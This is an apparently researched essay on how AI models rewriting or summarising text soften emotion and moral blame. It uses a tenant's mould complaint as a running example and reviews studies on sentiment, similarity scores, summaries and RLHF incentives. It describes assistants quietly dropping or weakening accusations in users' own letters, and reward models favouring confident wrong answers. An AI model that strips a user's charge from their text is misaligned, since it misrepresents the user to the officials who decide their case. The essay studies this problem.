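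The company that runs an assistant can also give it instructions that users may never see. The Oxford Internet Institute describes an experiment on Grok, the assistant on the social network X, in which researchers removed X's instructions one at a time. They found that an imbalance in how Grok treated posts came from a single line telling it to "challenge mainstream narratives if necessary".

### Neutral does not mean unemotional

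Abdulhai and colleagues found that the models added emotional language to the students' essays rather than removed it. They counted words from a standard list that links English words to emotions. In general revisions, positive words rose by 37–54% and negative words by 24–38%, while the students' own revisions changed most categories by less than 5%. The researchers describe the increase as roughly a doubling, but their measurements show a smaller rise.

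The neutral positions came from the essays about money and the emotional words from the essays about cars, so no one has shown that the same texts changed in both ways. A text easily could, because position and emotion are separate. An assistant could write that the tenant's family has endured "a deeply distressing and harmful situation", using more emotional words than her letter but blaming nobody. A word count would score this as stronger language, and would count "fatal" as negative in "the fatal Arizona collision" even though the phrase weakens the student's description.

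Results on tone differ between studies. In *CLEAR*, Huber and Niklaus (2025) asked six language models to improve argumentative texts, including the same student essays about self-driving cars, and compared the versions on 57 measures. They left out two models whose output was barely legible. The other four made the English texts more negative but made the German texts, which were very short, much more positive.

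The original English texts were mildly positive, and "more negative" here means that the rewritten ones were slightly less so. For the model that Huber and Niklaus examined most closely, a version of Llama 3.1, the average score fell from about 0.13 to 0.11 on a scale from −1 to 1. Scores fell by more than a fifth of their original value for about 46% of the texts and rose by that much for 27%. Most scores started near zero, so a drop from 0.10 to 0.07 would count as a clear negative shift. Huber and Niklaus conclude that the model tends to make texts more neutral, and their figures contain no evidence that it made anyone's criticism harsher.

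Huber and Niklaus also conclude that rewriting leaves the meaning of the texts unchanged, whereas Abdulhai and colleagues conclude from the same student essays that it changes the meaning. The two teams used different models and instructions, which may explain part of the disagreement. Neither team checked every essay claim by claim to see which claims remained. Huber and Niklaus relied on automatic measures and a close reading of ten texts from each collection.

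One of those measures gives some reason for doubt. A program labelled each sentence as a claim, a premise (a reason for a claim) or neither. After rewriting, the essays about cars had about five to nine fewer premises each. Some of the missing premises are probably still in the text, because the model often merged sentences, so two reasons in one long sentence would count as a single premise, and the program made a fair number of mistakes. But an ethical argument depends on its reasons, and this count can't distinguish merged reasons from lost ones, so it can't establish that the argument is intact.

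People may still prefer the rewrite. In a blind comparison, two reviewers with a background in computer science preferred it to the original 79% of the time. But they were judging which text was better, and nobody asked the original authors whether the rewrites still made their arguments.

The most direct evidence on strong feelings comes from a study by Yifei Wang, Ashkan Eshghi, Yi Ding and Ram Gopal of Warwick Business School, published in *PNAS Nexus* according to ScienceBlog's *AI Writing Tools Quietly Neutralize Human Emotions*. Maddox (2026) explains in *When AI Polishes Our Words, Does It Polish Away Our Feelings?* that the researchers had a language model paraphrase 50,000 tweets about climate change from 2019 to 2021, within Twitter's length limit. Strongly positive tweets became less positive and strongly negative ones less negative. The effect was larger for negative tweets, which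 Eshghi also stressed in comments to the technology news site DIGIT.

The effect remained when the researchers told the model to preserve the sentiment, when they told it to focus on grammar, and when they switched to a more advanced model. They also found it in thousands of product reviews, which are closer to complaints than essays about cars are.

The Warwick team then used the paraphrased tweets to repeat an earlier analysis of how the COVID-19 pandemic had affected the mood of tweets about climate change. According to Maddox, several relationships kept their direction but changed in strength. This matters to anyone who reads complaints in bulk, because if four hundred tenants each use AI to polish their letters, a manager could read a faithful summary of those letters and still underestimate how angry the tenants are.

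Negative language weakens in tweets but becomes more common in student essays, possibly because models move texts towards a moderate, professional tone. A furious tweet would become milder, while a plain student essay would gain adjectives and dramatic nouns. The studies also used different measures, as the Warwick team scored the tone of each tweet and Abdulhai and colleagues counted emotional words. No one has directly tested whether models move texts towards this tone. If they do, the tweets are a better guide than the essays to how a model would change the tenant's letter, because her letter is short and strongly negative.

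Moral language can survive AI rewriting, and a rewrite can apparently make the writer sound more principled. *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues, 2025) used texts by people who had answered questionnaires about their personality and values. The researchers trained programs to guess these traits from the original texts, then applied the programs to AI rewrites. The programs tended to infer stronger moral concerns and less empathy from the rewrites than the writers had reported. They weren't built to detect whether a rewrite still accuses anyone.

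Sentiment scores have the same limitation. "The landlord knew about the mould" contains no angry words, but it is the most serious factual charge in the tenant's letter. An assistant could cut that sentence and barely change the letter's tone, or cut "I am absolutely furious" from a different letter and make the tone much milder while leaving the charge intact. The Warwick results are therefore strong evidence that models weaken expressed feeling, but only indirect evidence that they weaken blame.

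### Why a similarity score can miss a lost accusation

Sourati and colleagues also measured whether rewriting preserved meaning. They had three older models, GPT-3.5, Llama 3 70B and Gemini Pro, rewrite more than 10,000 human texts, including essays, Reddit stories, news articles and political speeches. In 87% of cases, the rewrite scored above 0.95 out of 1 for similarity to the original. According to the press release, Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), this indicates that the models "largely maintained the original meaning".

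The score compares two embeddings. We can picture each one as an arrow, with its list of numbers giving the direction. The similarity score is the cosine of the angle between the arrows:

similarity = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

We get the top part by multiplying each number in one list by the number in the same position in the other, then adding up the results. The bottom part is the lengths of the two arrows multiplied together. The score is 1 if both arrows point the same way and 0 if the texts have nothing in common.

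The simplest embedding counts words, so we can work out a score by hand. The tenant's letter reads, "The landlord knew about the mould and let my children breathe it for two winters. That is cruelty, and he owes us an apology." The words "the" and "and" each occur twice, and the other twenty words each occur once. Squaring these counts and adding them gives 4 + 4 + 20 = 28, so the length of the arrow is the square root of 28.

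Suppose an assistant replaces "cruelty" with "unfortunate". The new letter's arrow is the same length, and the two letters share every word but one, so the top of the formula is 27. The score is 27/28, or about 0.96. Here are two other changes for comparison.

| Change to the letter | What happens to the accusation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| "cruelty" becomes "unfortunate" | It loses its moral verdict | 0.96 |
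| "knew" becomes "never knew" | The landlord is now ignorant of the mould | 0.98 |
| "Our landlord was aware of this damp, yet he allowed my kids to inhale spores through two winters. Such treatment was cruel. We deserve his apology." | It survives almost intact | 0.21 |

The most faithful version gets by far the lowest score, and the version that contradicts the tenant gets the highest.

Modern embeddings are much better than this. Sourati and colleagues used OpenAI's text-embedding-ada-002, which learned from a large amount of text that words such as "kids" and "children" have similar meanings. The model would probably give the third version a high score. But it still represents the whole letter with a single arrow, and the letter's subject strongly influences where that arrow points.

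A simplified embedding might have only two numbers, one for how much a text is about mould in a rented home and one for how much it blames somebody. The tenant's letter might be (10, 3), and a summary that keeps the subject but removes all the blame would be (10, 0). The score is 100 divided by the product of the two lengths, 10.44 and 10, which is about 0.96. Real embeddings have many more numbers, and no single one stands for blame, but a summary can still lose the blame and score highly. The more detail a letter contains about rooms, dates and repairs, the less its one sentence of condemnation affects the score.

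The 87% figure therefore can't show whether the models in the study removed accusations, and many of the texts contained none to begin with. Sourati and colleagues used no separate control group for the scores because they treated each original text as its own baseline. To interpret 0.95, though, we would want to know how the original scores against a copy with its verdict removed, and against a separately written text on the same subject. If those scores were also above 0.95, the result would be little help in judging whether the verdict had survived.

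In one of the study's examples, a story's narrator is strapped to a chair and describes jerking against the bindings. GPT-3.5 rewrote the passage in different styles, and in the academic version the narrator's ability to move became "limited torsional mobility of the torso remained". That version still includes the straps, the chair and the squeaking, but it no longer mentions a person who is struggling. A witness statement rewritten in that style would still describe the scene but would no longer mention the victim.

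Xu, Zhu and colleagues had four models continue or reply to discussions of climate change from Twitter and Reddit. The models stayed close to the human texts in meaning but consistently weakened negative emotions, often making them neutral or even positive. These were new texts rather than paraphrases, but the result is direct evidence that a model can score well on a measure of meaning while weakening a text's emotion.

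The uncertainty also applies to low scores. The large embedding shifts that Abdulhai and colleagues measured show that the models changed the essays a great deal, but not which claims changed. Finding that out requires reading both versions or asking a specific question about them, such as whether they blame the same person for the same act.

### What news summaries keep

A summary has to leave things out, so moral language is at greater risk than in an edit that keeps the text's length. Liscio and colleagues tested whether better instructions could protect it. They had Llama-3-70B summarise each of 60 news articles in up to 200 words, using five different sets of instructions. Crowd workers marked the passages in each article that seemed morally framed and then rated how well each summary preserved them. Eight media experts scored the summaries of 24 of the articles, and their explanations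 supplied the labels for lost and added framing.

| Instruction | Expert score (1–5) | Crowd score (1–5) | Labels for lost framing | Labels for added framing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarise the article | 2.83 | 3.15 | 57.9% | 2.6% |
| Preserve its moral framing | 3.46 | 3.22 | 34.7% | 14.3% |
| List the moral words, then keep them | 3.67 | 3.20 | 21.3% | 23.4% |
| Keep the words that human annotators marked | 3.71 | 3.33 | 41.7% | 16.7% |
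| Keep the words that a trained classifier picked | 3.96 | 3.40 | 2.4% | 2.4% |

Asking the model to preserve the moral framing accounts for more than half of the improvement in the experts' scores. The instruction is one sentence long, and a housing officer could add it to any request. But the crowd workers barely noticed a difference, and the share of the experts' labels that marked added framing rose to 14.3%.

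Providing a list of moral words worked better, but only if the list was good. When the models had to find the words themselves, they scored between 22 and 24 against the human annotators' choices, on a scale from 0 to 100 that rewards right words and penalises wrong ones. A smaller model that the researchers had trained on such choices scored 47, which is still far from perfect, but both experts and crowd workers gave its summaries the highest average scores.

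The differences among the four methods for preserving framing are less certain than the table suggests. With 24 articles, the experts' scores clearly separated plain summaries from the four methods but didn't separate the methods from one another. Crowd workers gave higher scores to the two methods that used human annotations, but even these scored at most a quarter of a point above plain summaries on a five-point scale.

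Summaries based on the annotators' own list (fourth row of the table) kept about ten of the marked words on average, compared with fewer than nine for the classifier's list and six for a plain summary. Yet 41.7% of the experts' labels for these summaries were for lost moral framing. Liscio and colleagues suggest that a summary crowded with moral words may dilute the article's main points.

They also checked whether automatic scores could replace human judges. They tried measures of factual agreement with the article, a measure of how useful the summary was for understanding the article, and a count of the moral words the summary kept. None of these correlated significantly with the crowd workers' ratings of moral framing. A developer who relies on such measures could therefore approve a summariser without learning whether it preserves accusations.

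Quotations made up only 9% of the articles' text but contained 16% of the words that annotators had marked as moral. Articles had about 4.3 quotations on average, and plain summaries had about 1.2. The three methods that gave the model words to keep raised the summaries' average to between 3.3 and 4.0. A summary of the tenant's letter could keep her verdict by quoting the single word "cruelty".

A journalist usually reports a conflict between other people, and the article may contain several moral views, whereas the tenant wrote her letter of complaint to convey one view. A summary of a news article may still be fair if it omits one of several quotations, but little of the tenant's letter remains once her accusation is gone.

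### Readers who have to decide

None of these experiments used letters of complaint, formal accusations or witness statements. The closest material in the research discussed so far is the life-story interviews that Subbiah and colleagues studied and the Reddit comments in *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy*, which blame one side in a personal dispute. Product reviews are also fairly close, but the Warwick team measured their sentiment, not whether a reader could still tell what the seller had done wrong. Estimates of how often an assistant would soften the tenant's letter therefore have to be based on other kinds of text, and most come from models older or smaller than the best available in late 2026.

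Researchers have measured the position an essay takes, the words it uses and whether its author recognises their own voice. The larger gap is that they have not tested whether an official who receives the AI version still recognises an accusation and treats it as one. The experiments on "officer-involved" wording suggest that a paraphrase could affect this, but their participants were not deciding a case.

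Abdulhai and colleagues examined about 18,000 peer reviews of papers submitted to a major AI conference in 2026. Each paper had one human review and one that a detection program classified as AI-generated. On a scale from 0 to 10, the AI reviews gave an average score of 4.43 and the human reviews gave 4.13. The paper's abstract describes the gap as a full point, but these averages differ by only 0.3. Problems with clarity made up a much smaller share of the weaknesses in AI reviews than in human reviews, while problems with scalability and reproducibility made up a larger share.

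Each pair of reviews dealt with the same paper, so differences in paper quality can't explain the gap. Differences between reviewers might, since people who let AI write a review may be less thorough or more lenient to begin with. The study also can't show that a model softened anyone's criticism, because nobody knows whether the reviewer would have written something harsher without it. It does show that AI-written text is already reaching decision-makers in a setting where the rules forbid it.

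Some evidence also suggests that milder wording could help an author. For *When AI Rewrites the News*, Khatiwada, Pappu and colleagues (2026) used language models to produce versions of real news articles with neutral or extreme sentiment and with balanced or one-sided framing. About 180 people in the United States read one of these versions, and another 45 served as a control group. Extreme sentiment provoked more negative emotions and made the articles seem less trustworthy. Even a balanced article seemed more biased when its language was extreme.

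Khatiwada and colleagues' finding doesn't necessarily mean that the tenant should let the assistant tone her letter down, because readers expect a news article to be impartial and don't expect that of a mother complaining about her children's bedroom. The study also varied how extreme the language was, which is different from removing the accusation. For example, "The landlord knew about the mould and did nothing for two winters" accuses him in calm language.

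An experiment on complaints would need to separate the effect of a milder tone from the effect of a missing charge. Researchers could give housing officers the same letters in three versions: the original, a calmer version that keeps every charge, and an assistant's ordinary paraphrase. They could record whether each officer identifies who is accused and of what, how far the officer believes the tenant, and whether the officer opens a case. If the calmer version did as well as the original and the ordinary paraphrase did worse, the harm would come from the missing charge rather than the milder tone.

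## How training shapes the way models express judgment

Developers trained all the models that softened essays and tweets in two stages, first to predict text of every sort and then to give answers that people rate highly. Either stage might explain why an assistant turns "That is cruelty" into "concern". The text it learned from may contain far more measured prose than angry letters, or the people who rated its answers may have preferred calm ones. The company may also have decided that its assistant should avoid taking sides.

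All of these would affect a model's evaluative register, which is how direct, hedged, personal or formal it usually is when expressing judgment. They would need different remedies, though, because a company can rewrite a policy much more easily than it can replace the books and web pages that a model learned from.

### The stages of training

In the first stage of training, called pretraining, a model learns to predict text from an enormous collection of web pages, books and computer code. The resulting base model continues a text and doesn't reliably answer a request. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) gives an example from Llama 3.1 405B, a large base model. Given "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the model starts with George W. Bush, then continues with the governor of Florida, an internet gambling law and the calendar for 2009. Given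 the tenant's letter, a base model might produce another angry paragraph, the landlord's reply or the footer of a housing website.

The next stage is instruction tuning. Developers collect requests with good answers, and the model learns to predict the answers. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the OpenAI paper that set the pattern for ChatGPT, used demonstrations written by hired workers. Such demonstrations can influence register. If most of the sample complaints open with "I am writing to express my concern", the model will pick up that opening before anyone has compared two answers.

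In the next stage, comparison, the model writes several answers to one request, and raters say which they prefer. Developers use these choices to train a reward model, a second model that scores answers. In the last stage, optimisation, the language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm makes high-scoring answers more probable. The process from comparison to optimisation is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

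Training can greatly change what people think of a model. In the OpenAI paper, raters preferred the answers of a tuned model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

Lambert describes preference training as largely about style and tastes that are hard to quantify. It is now only one part of what developers do after pretraining. A newer method rewards answers that a program can check, such as the solution to a maths problem. A program can't check a letter of complaint that way, so the letter's wording probably depends more on the demonstrations and the comparisons. Some developers also skip the reward model and adjust the language model directly from the comparisons, and some have a model make the comparisons.

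### How a slight preference becomes a strong habit

Reward models usually rely on a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It converts the scores of two answers, r(A) and r(B), into the probability that a rater prefers A:

P(A preferred to B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B))

If the scores are equal, the probability is 50%. The probability depends only on the gap between the scores, so adding ten to both does not change it. During training, an algorithm adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit the raters' choices as well as possible.

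Suppose a tenant asks a model to improve her letter of complaint. A blunt version says that the landlord knew about the mould and let her children breathe it. A calm version says, "I was disappointed that the mould went untreated for two winters." Raters comparing many such pairs might choose the calm version only slightly more often. Juzek and Ward (2025), in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, measured a similarly slight preference, 52.4% to 47.6%, when people chose between scientific abstracts with more and fewer of the words that a tuned model favours.

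A 52.4% preference gives the calm version a score higher by the natural logarithm of 0.524/0.476, which is about 0.096. What happens next depends on how hard the developers optimise. A model that pursued the score alone could drift into strange text that happens to score well, so developers usually subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model. The size of the penalty is a number, β. If the optimisation fully succeeds, the odds of a calm version change like this:

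new odds = old odds × e^(score gap / β)

Say that the model initially writes calm and blunt versions equally often.

| Penalty (β) | Odds of a calm version multiplied by | Calm versions after optimisation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.10 | 52.4% |
| 0.1 | 2.6 | 72% |
| 0.05 | 6.8 | 87% |
| 0.02 | 122 | 99% |

With β at 1, the model reproduces the raters' own split. Developers commonly use much smaller values, which turn a preference that raters would hardly notice in themselves into the model's normal behaviour. Raters chose the blunt version nearly half the time, but with β at 0.05 the model writes it only about one time in eight. A simpler method has the same effect. If the model writes four drafts and the developers keep the one with the highest score, they keep a calm draft unless all four are blunt, which means they keep a calm one 94% of the time.

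The same arithmetic can protect an accusation. Suppose the calm version also leaves out the landlord's knowledge, and raters who notice this prefer the complete version by 60 to 40, other things being equal. That preference gives the blunt version an advantage of 0.405, far more than the 0.096 it loses for its tone. At a β of 0.05, the model would then write the calm, incomplete version about twice in a thousand letters. This protection depends largely on whether raters compare each answer with the original, because a rater who skims or sees only the two summaries can't tell what is missing and can judge only how they sound.

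In real training, answers differ in many ways at once, reward models learn the raters' preferences imperfectly, and developers stop long before the optimisation is complete. The example shows that slight preferences could produce a strong habit, but we would need evidence from actual models to know whether they did.

### Three explanations for a muted register

Comparing a base model with its tuned version would provide the most useful evidence, because the two share the same pretraining text. The three explanations imply different results for this comparison.

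| Explanation | Base model | Tuned version | Other signs to look for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal training text | Already muted | About equally muted | The gap with human writers is widest in informal genres |
| Rater preferences | Close to human writers | Muted, mainly after the preference stage | Reward models give calmer text higher scores |
| Developer policy | Close to human writers | Muted on the subjects the policy covers | Companies differ, and a new policy changes the register |

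The comparison tests the first explanation better than it separates the other two. A policy can reach a model through demonstrations, the instructions raters receive, or hidden instructions included when people use the model. When a rater marks down angry language to follow a guideline, the rating looks like personal taste in the data.

The explanations are also compatible. A model learns many registers in pretraining, from the formal prose of books and legal notices to furious forum posts, and later training may make the formal register its default.

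### Words of obligation

The fullest evidence for the first explanation comes from *The Deontic Gap* (Hart, Allred and colleagues, 2026), which compares how often people and AI use deontic modals such as "must", "should" and "have to". For one comparison, the researchers took 150 essays by 8th- and 10th-grade students, on subjects such as library censorship and the effects of computers, and had GPT-4o answer the same questions in the role of a student. The students used 52.9 deontic modals per 10,000 words, and GPT-4o used 25.3.

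| Kind of writing | People, per 10,000 words | AI, per 10,000 words |
|---|---|---|
| Student essays | 52.9 | 25.3 |
| Answers to questions | 29.2 | 21.8 |
| Short fiction | 25.7 | 7.6 |
| Narratives from news articles | 13.5 | 9.9 |

The material closest to a moral dispute was a set of replies to people seeking personal advice or asking whether they had behaved badly. Human replies contained about 50 of these words per 10,000, while replies from eleven models from seven organisations contained between 13.0 and 33.5.

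The models use some words of obligation less than people do and others more. Across the news narratives and the answers to questions, people wrote "have to" about three times as often as AI did (5.3 against 1.7 per 10,000 words), but AI more often wrote "must" (3.4 against 2.5) and "need to" (5.3 against 4.4). The use of "need to" depends heavily on genre, since GPT-4o hardly used it in the student essays (0.3 against 7.7).

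Hart and colleagues argue that "must" and "need to" suit rules and instructions, while "have to" and "should" more often express what people demand of one another. For example, they compare two stories about a mother who fears that her daughter is turning into a Disney princess. In the human story, a character cries, "I have to! I have to, for my own safety!" In GPT-4o's version, somebody says that they "really need to talk about these proposals". If the tenant had written "He should have fixed this by October", her reproach would depend on "should", which models use less.

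Individual texts varied widely around these averages. Many short texts by people and by GPT-4o contained none of these words, and the student's essay had the higher rate in only 57% of the pairs. The gap comes mostly from people who use such words at very high rates. The counts also include uses unrelated to blame, such as having to catch a train.

More importantly, GPT-4o was writing new texts, so it had no existing "should" to keep or delete. A model that rarely uses a word in its own writing may still keep it when rewriting a letter. The findings describe the register a model is likely to drift towards when it rewrites something, but they don't measure how many of the tenant's own words it would drop.

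Hart and colleagues think formal training text is the most likely cause. The rates for AI fall within the range of published books over the past century, whereas people writing informally often exceed it. The gap also appears in models from companies that tuned them independently but probably trained them on much the same web pages and books. This second argument is weaker than it looks, because the companies also use similar tuning methods. If their raters have similar tastes, that would make the models alike too.

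One of the researchers' tests went against the simplest version of the explanation. If models follow published prose, they should match human usage most closely on words that have become more common in books. "Need to" became much more common between 1960 and 2019, and models use it freely. But across all seven words tested, the relationship ran weakly in the opposite direction, and models underused "have to" and "should" regardless of how their use in books had changed. Seven words are too few to settle the question. The researchers accept that alignment training probably matters too, but they leave open how much each factor contributes. They tested only tuned models, so they had no base model for comparison.

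### Base models and their tuned versions

Reinhart, Markey and colleagues (2024) did make that comparison in *Do LLMs write like humans?*, though for grammar in general. They gave six models about the first 500 words of thousands of human texts, including news, fiction, academic papers and film scripts, and asked for 500 more words in the same style. They then compared each continuation with what the human author wrote next, using 66 features of grammar and style.

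The base versions of Llama 3 used most stylistic features at close to human rates, but the tuned versions and GPT-4o did not. Tuned models used nominalisations such as "exposure" at 1.5 to 2 times the human rate, and present participial clauses ("leaning on his agility") at 2 to 5 times. Larger models were no closer to human style than smaller ones.

Formal training text does not easily explain all of this, because a base model and its tuned version share the same pretraining. The task did favour base models somewhat, since pretraining teaches a model to continue text. Still, the result means that Llama 3 had learned to write in ordinary human registers and that tuning made it less likely to do so, even on request.

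The extra nominalisations can weaken the tenant's complaint because they make it easy to leave out the landlord. But GPT-4o used the agentless passive, as in "the mould was ignored", only about half as often as people did. Nominalisations are therefore more useful than passives to check when looking for omitted wrongdoers in AI text.

Rewriting seems to push texts in a similar direction. Abdulhai and colleagues found that models cut pronouns in the students' writing by 31–56%, even in edits the researchers called minimal. Those models were all tuned, so we can't tell whether their base versions would have kept more of them.

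*Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) also compares base and tuned models. A base version of Llama 3.1 came closest to human style overall, and davinci-002, an old OpenAI base model, also did very well. The researchers suggest that this is partly because davinci-002 was the last OpenAI model whose training data contained no text written by earlier AI models. This complicates future comparisons, because a muted base model trained on the output of tuned models may have picked up the preferences of an earlier model's raters along with its formal prose.

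None of this shows which part of tuning is responsible. Reinhart and colleagues mention raters' preferences and the choice of practice tasks as possibilities, but companies don't document their tuning well enough for anyone to decide between them. Some differences look more like company policy than raters' taste. For example, the tuned models used certain obscenities less than a hundredth as often as people did, and a company would have obvious reasons to train models to avoid them.

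To examine the raters' influence more directly, Juzek and Ward gave the first halves of nearly 10,000 medical abstracts from 2020 to the base and tuned versions of a small Llama model and had each version write the rest. The base version used the adjective "nuanced" 0.6 times per million words, and the tuned version used it 51.4 times. For the verb "underscore", the rates were 4.3 and 124.9.

They then tested whether people like such words. The tuned model wrote hundreds of versions of each of 50 abstracts, and the researchers selected 30 pairs in which one version had many of the favoured words and the other had few. They recruited 400 participants from countries such as Kenya, Nigeria and the Philippines, where technology companies often hire raters. After excluding careless participants, they had 4,039 ratings, of which 52.4% were for the version with more of the words.

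Tuning made certain words more common, and people resembling real raters slightly preferred texts that contained them, as we would expect if ratings caused the increase. The exception was "nuanced", the word that had increased most. When the wordier version contained it, only 46.6% of ratings favored that version. The researchers suggest that the word may have become conspicuous enough to put people off. The two versions in a pair may have differed in other ways, and the two Llama models also differ in instruction tuning and safety training.

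The words that AI-assisted writing overuses can change over time. Hubarava and Ineichen (2026), in *Accelerated Drift of Scientific Prose in the LLM Era*, tracked the abstracts of about 639,000 preprints and found that the use of "delve" rose sharply after ChatGPT appeared, then fell back. Writers may have learned to delete it, or newer models may produce it less. A finding about the register of one generation of models may likewise not hold for the next.

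### Confident text and hedged text

Raters don't like hedges such as "I think" and "perhaps" in answers to factual questions, which suggests that they don't like every kind of softness. *Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) compared three versions of GPT-3: a base model, an instruction-tuned one and one that had also gone through RLHF. When prompted to express how certain they were, the first two used more expressions of doubt than of certainty, while the RLHF version used more expressions of certainty.

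This comparison comes closest to isolating the preference stage, because it includes a model that had instruction tuning without RLHF. It suggests that RLHF made the model sound more confident, contrary to the usual picture of assistants as timid.

The researchers also examined the human comparisons that OpenAssistant, an open-source project, used to train a reward model. Expressions of doubt appeared in 5.02% of the texts raters rejected and 4.47% of those they chose. Expressions of certainty were also slightly more common in rejected texts. Raters seem to have preferred plain statements with neither, though the differences are small.

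The reward model's scores differed widely. For questions about capital cities, answers that opened with a plain statement scored 4.03 on average, compared with 0.82 for expressions of certainty and −1.86 for expressions of doubt. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the gap between plain and doubtful answers implies odds of about 360 to 1 in favour of the plain one. The model scored only the openings of answers, such as "I think it's", so these scores may exaggerate the differences between complete answers. They still suggest that a reward model can magnify a slight human preference before optimisation begins.

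*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) found the same tendency in five newer reward models, including some of the best available. All five tended to score a wrong answer higher when it was stated directly than when it began with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think". When the correct answer began with that phrase, the models' accuracy in picking it over a wrong one fell by 22.6% on average.

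An accusation can be softened without being hedged, though. "The tenant expresses concern about mould and requests a response" contains no "perhaps" or "I think", but it leaves out the blame. A reward for plain statements would not discourage it. Such a reward might discourage a more faithful sentence, "The tenant says that the landlord knew; we have not checked this", because the second half admits uncertainty. That is a guess, since both studies used questions with right and wrong answers and neither scored paraphrases of complaints.

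Fixes to a reward model can also go too far. Developers used to worry that reward models favoured long answers, and the makers of some recent ones selected training data to prevent this. Fein and colleagues found that several of these now penalise length and sometimes score a concise wrong answer above a long correct one. A reward model with that fault might also favour the summary that leaves out the two winters.

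### A reward that produced more "must"

An experiment at Google DeepMind shows that reinforcement learning can make a model's moral language much more forceful. In *Consistency Is Not Validity*, De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026) tested whether a model that argues better also judges better. They took 156 moral dilemmas from four classic novels and used a logic program to confirm that each involved two duties that no action could satisfy together. A small model, Gemma-4 4B, then argued each dilemma from five ethical viewpoints, such as utilitarianism and the ethics of care.

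For each prompt, the model wrote eight answers and then judged every pair in both orders, for a total of 56 judgments. If it picked a different winner when the order changed, the researchers counted a tie. They scored the answers with a version of the Bradley-Terry formula that allows for ties, then used reinforcement learning, without human raters, to make the winning kinds of answer more probable.

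The model's use of "must" and "should" rose by 1.01 standard deviations from its first pass through the dilemmas to its second. Much of this rise was associated with longer answers, and it fell to 0.26 when the researchers controlled for length. No other stylistic feature they tracked was more strongly linked to winning than the use of these words. The model also used "because" and "though" less and "thus" more, so it shifted from weighing considerations towards stating conclusions.

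The change carried over to a different task. On posts asking for personal advice, the share of indirect replies fell from 25.5% to 6.2% when the model itself did the scoring. When a larger model not used in the training did the scoring, the share still fell, by 10.6 percentage points.

The model wrote more forcefully, but its moral judgment did not improve. It sided with whoever was telling the story about as often as before (44.0%, compared with 45.3%), and it accepted the writer's framing of a problem more often (7.5%, compared with 5.2%). On a test that asks for the moral of a fable, its accuracy fell from 56.5% to 53.4%. A developer who rewarded firm language to protect the tenant's accusation might therefore get an assistant that sounds firm about everything, including claims she never made.

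Nothing about reinforcement learning inherently makes moral language milder. The direction depends on what earns the reward. The model's judgments of argument quality also agreed fairly well with people's, since when it gave a consistent verdict on a pair of human-written arguments, it chose the one people had rated higher 78.5% of the time. So human raters might also reward "must" when asked to pick the better argument. But the question a company asks could matter as much as who its raters are, because the same people might choose the calmer text if asked which reply is more helpful or polite.

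The experiment used one small model that was already instruction-tuned, and the researchers ran each version of the training only once. Two variations on the method produced almost the same rise in "must" and "should", so the result probably isn't a fluke. But because the same model was both writer and judge, nobody knows whether a separate judge would have rewarded the same register.

Prompting can also change how a model expresses judgment. When De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues put four suitable examples in the original model's prompt, indirect replies fell to 0.1%, but the model accepted the writer's framing in 29.0% of posts.

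In *Artificial Epanorthosis*, Boggia (2026) studied emphatic corrections such as "This is not a course. It is a journey" and found that a one-line instruction cut their use in Italian by between half and nearly three-quarters. Three Claude models used these corrections about twice as often as human orators in speeches, but only about a fifth as often as people in informal answers to questions. The samples were small, and neither difference would survive a strict statistical correction. If the differences hold, these models are more emphatic than people in genres that call for grand language and less emphatic where people would be arguing with one another.

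Instructions have their limits too, as the Warwick experiment on tweets showed.

### How far RLHF explains softened accusations

There is good evidence that tuning changes how models write. Tuned models differ from their base versions in grammar and vocabulary, and they write less like humans. There is more limited evidence that RLHF in particular is responsible. That evidence is strongest for expressions of doubt, where the change appeared between an instruction-tuned GPT-3 and one with RLHF, and where both raters and reward models scored hedged answers lower. For overused words, the evidence is suggestive. *More Aligned, Less Diverse?* (2026) notes that little research has examined how instruction tuning and RLHF affect the variety of a model's grammar.

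None of these studies showed that RLHF makes a model weaken someone else's accusation, because none compared how a base model and its tuned version rewrite the same accusation. Tuned models write in a noun-heavy style, so it is plausible that raters taught the assistant to drop the tenant's blame, but this is an inference. Formal training text may well contribute, and Hart and colleagues' findings on words of obligation fit either cause.

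Researchers could test this directly with an open model whose developers have released a version from each stage of training. They could have every version rewrite the same letters and check whether each rewrite still blames the same person for the same act. The base model would need a few examples of edited letters in its prompt, because it can't follow instructions reliably. If blame disappeared in the base model's rewrites, the training text would be the most likely cause. If it disappeared only after training on the comparisons, the ratings would probably be the cause, and researchers could then check whether the reward model scores a blunt letter below a calm one that makes the same charges.

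Even that would not separate the raters' taste from the company's policy, since raters usually work from a company's instructions. Those instructions would be the most useful thing for a company to publish. If they tell raters to mark down accusatory language, the company decided to penalize the tenant's tone, even if it looks as though the raters disliked it.

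## Neutrality in one's own voice and fidelity to someone else's

A company could have a respectable reason for telling raters to mark down accusatory language. Its assistant is used by both tenants and landlords, and by people on every side of most political disputes, so the company may not want it to take sides. But an assistant that writes "cruelty" in a summary of the tenant's letter is not obviously taking the tenant's side.

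Neutrality requires a speaker to avoid taking sides on a disputed question in her own voice, while fidelity requires her to report other people's judgments as they made them. Suppose a tenant complains about mould and accuses her landlord of cruelty. A housing officer who writes "The landlord was cruel" before anyone has investigated is not being neutral. If the officer writes "The tenant is unhappy about some mould", the report is unfaithful because it leaves out the accusation. The officer can meet both requirements by writing "The tenant accuses the landlord of cruelty".

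An officer who wrote "The landlord was cruel" has to retract it if an inspector later proves that the landlord had never heard of the mould, but an officer who reported that the tenant called the landlord cruel does not.

### The argument for a neutral paraphrase

The argument that a neutral assistant should write neutral paraphrases is short and tempting:

1. An assistant should not assert disputed moral judgments.
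2. Whatever an assistant includes in a paraphrase, it asserts.
3. "The landlord was cruel" is a disputed moral judgment.
4. Therefore an assistant's paraphrase should not include that judgment.

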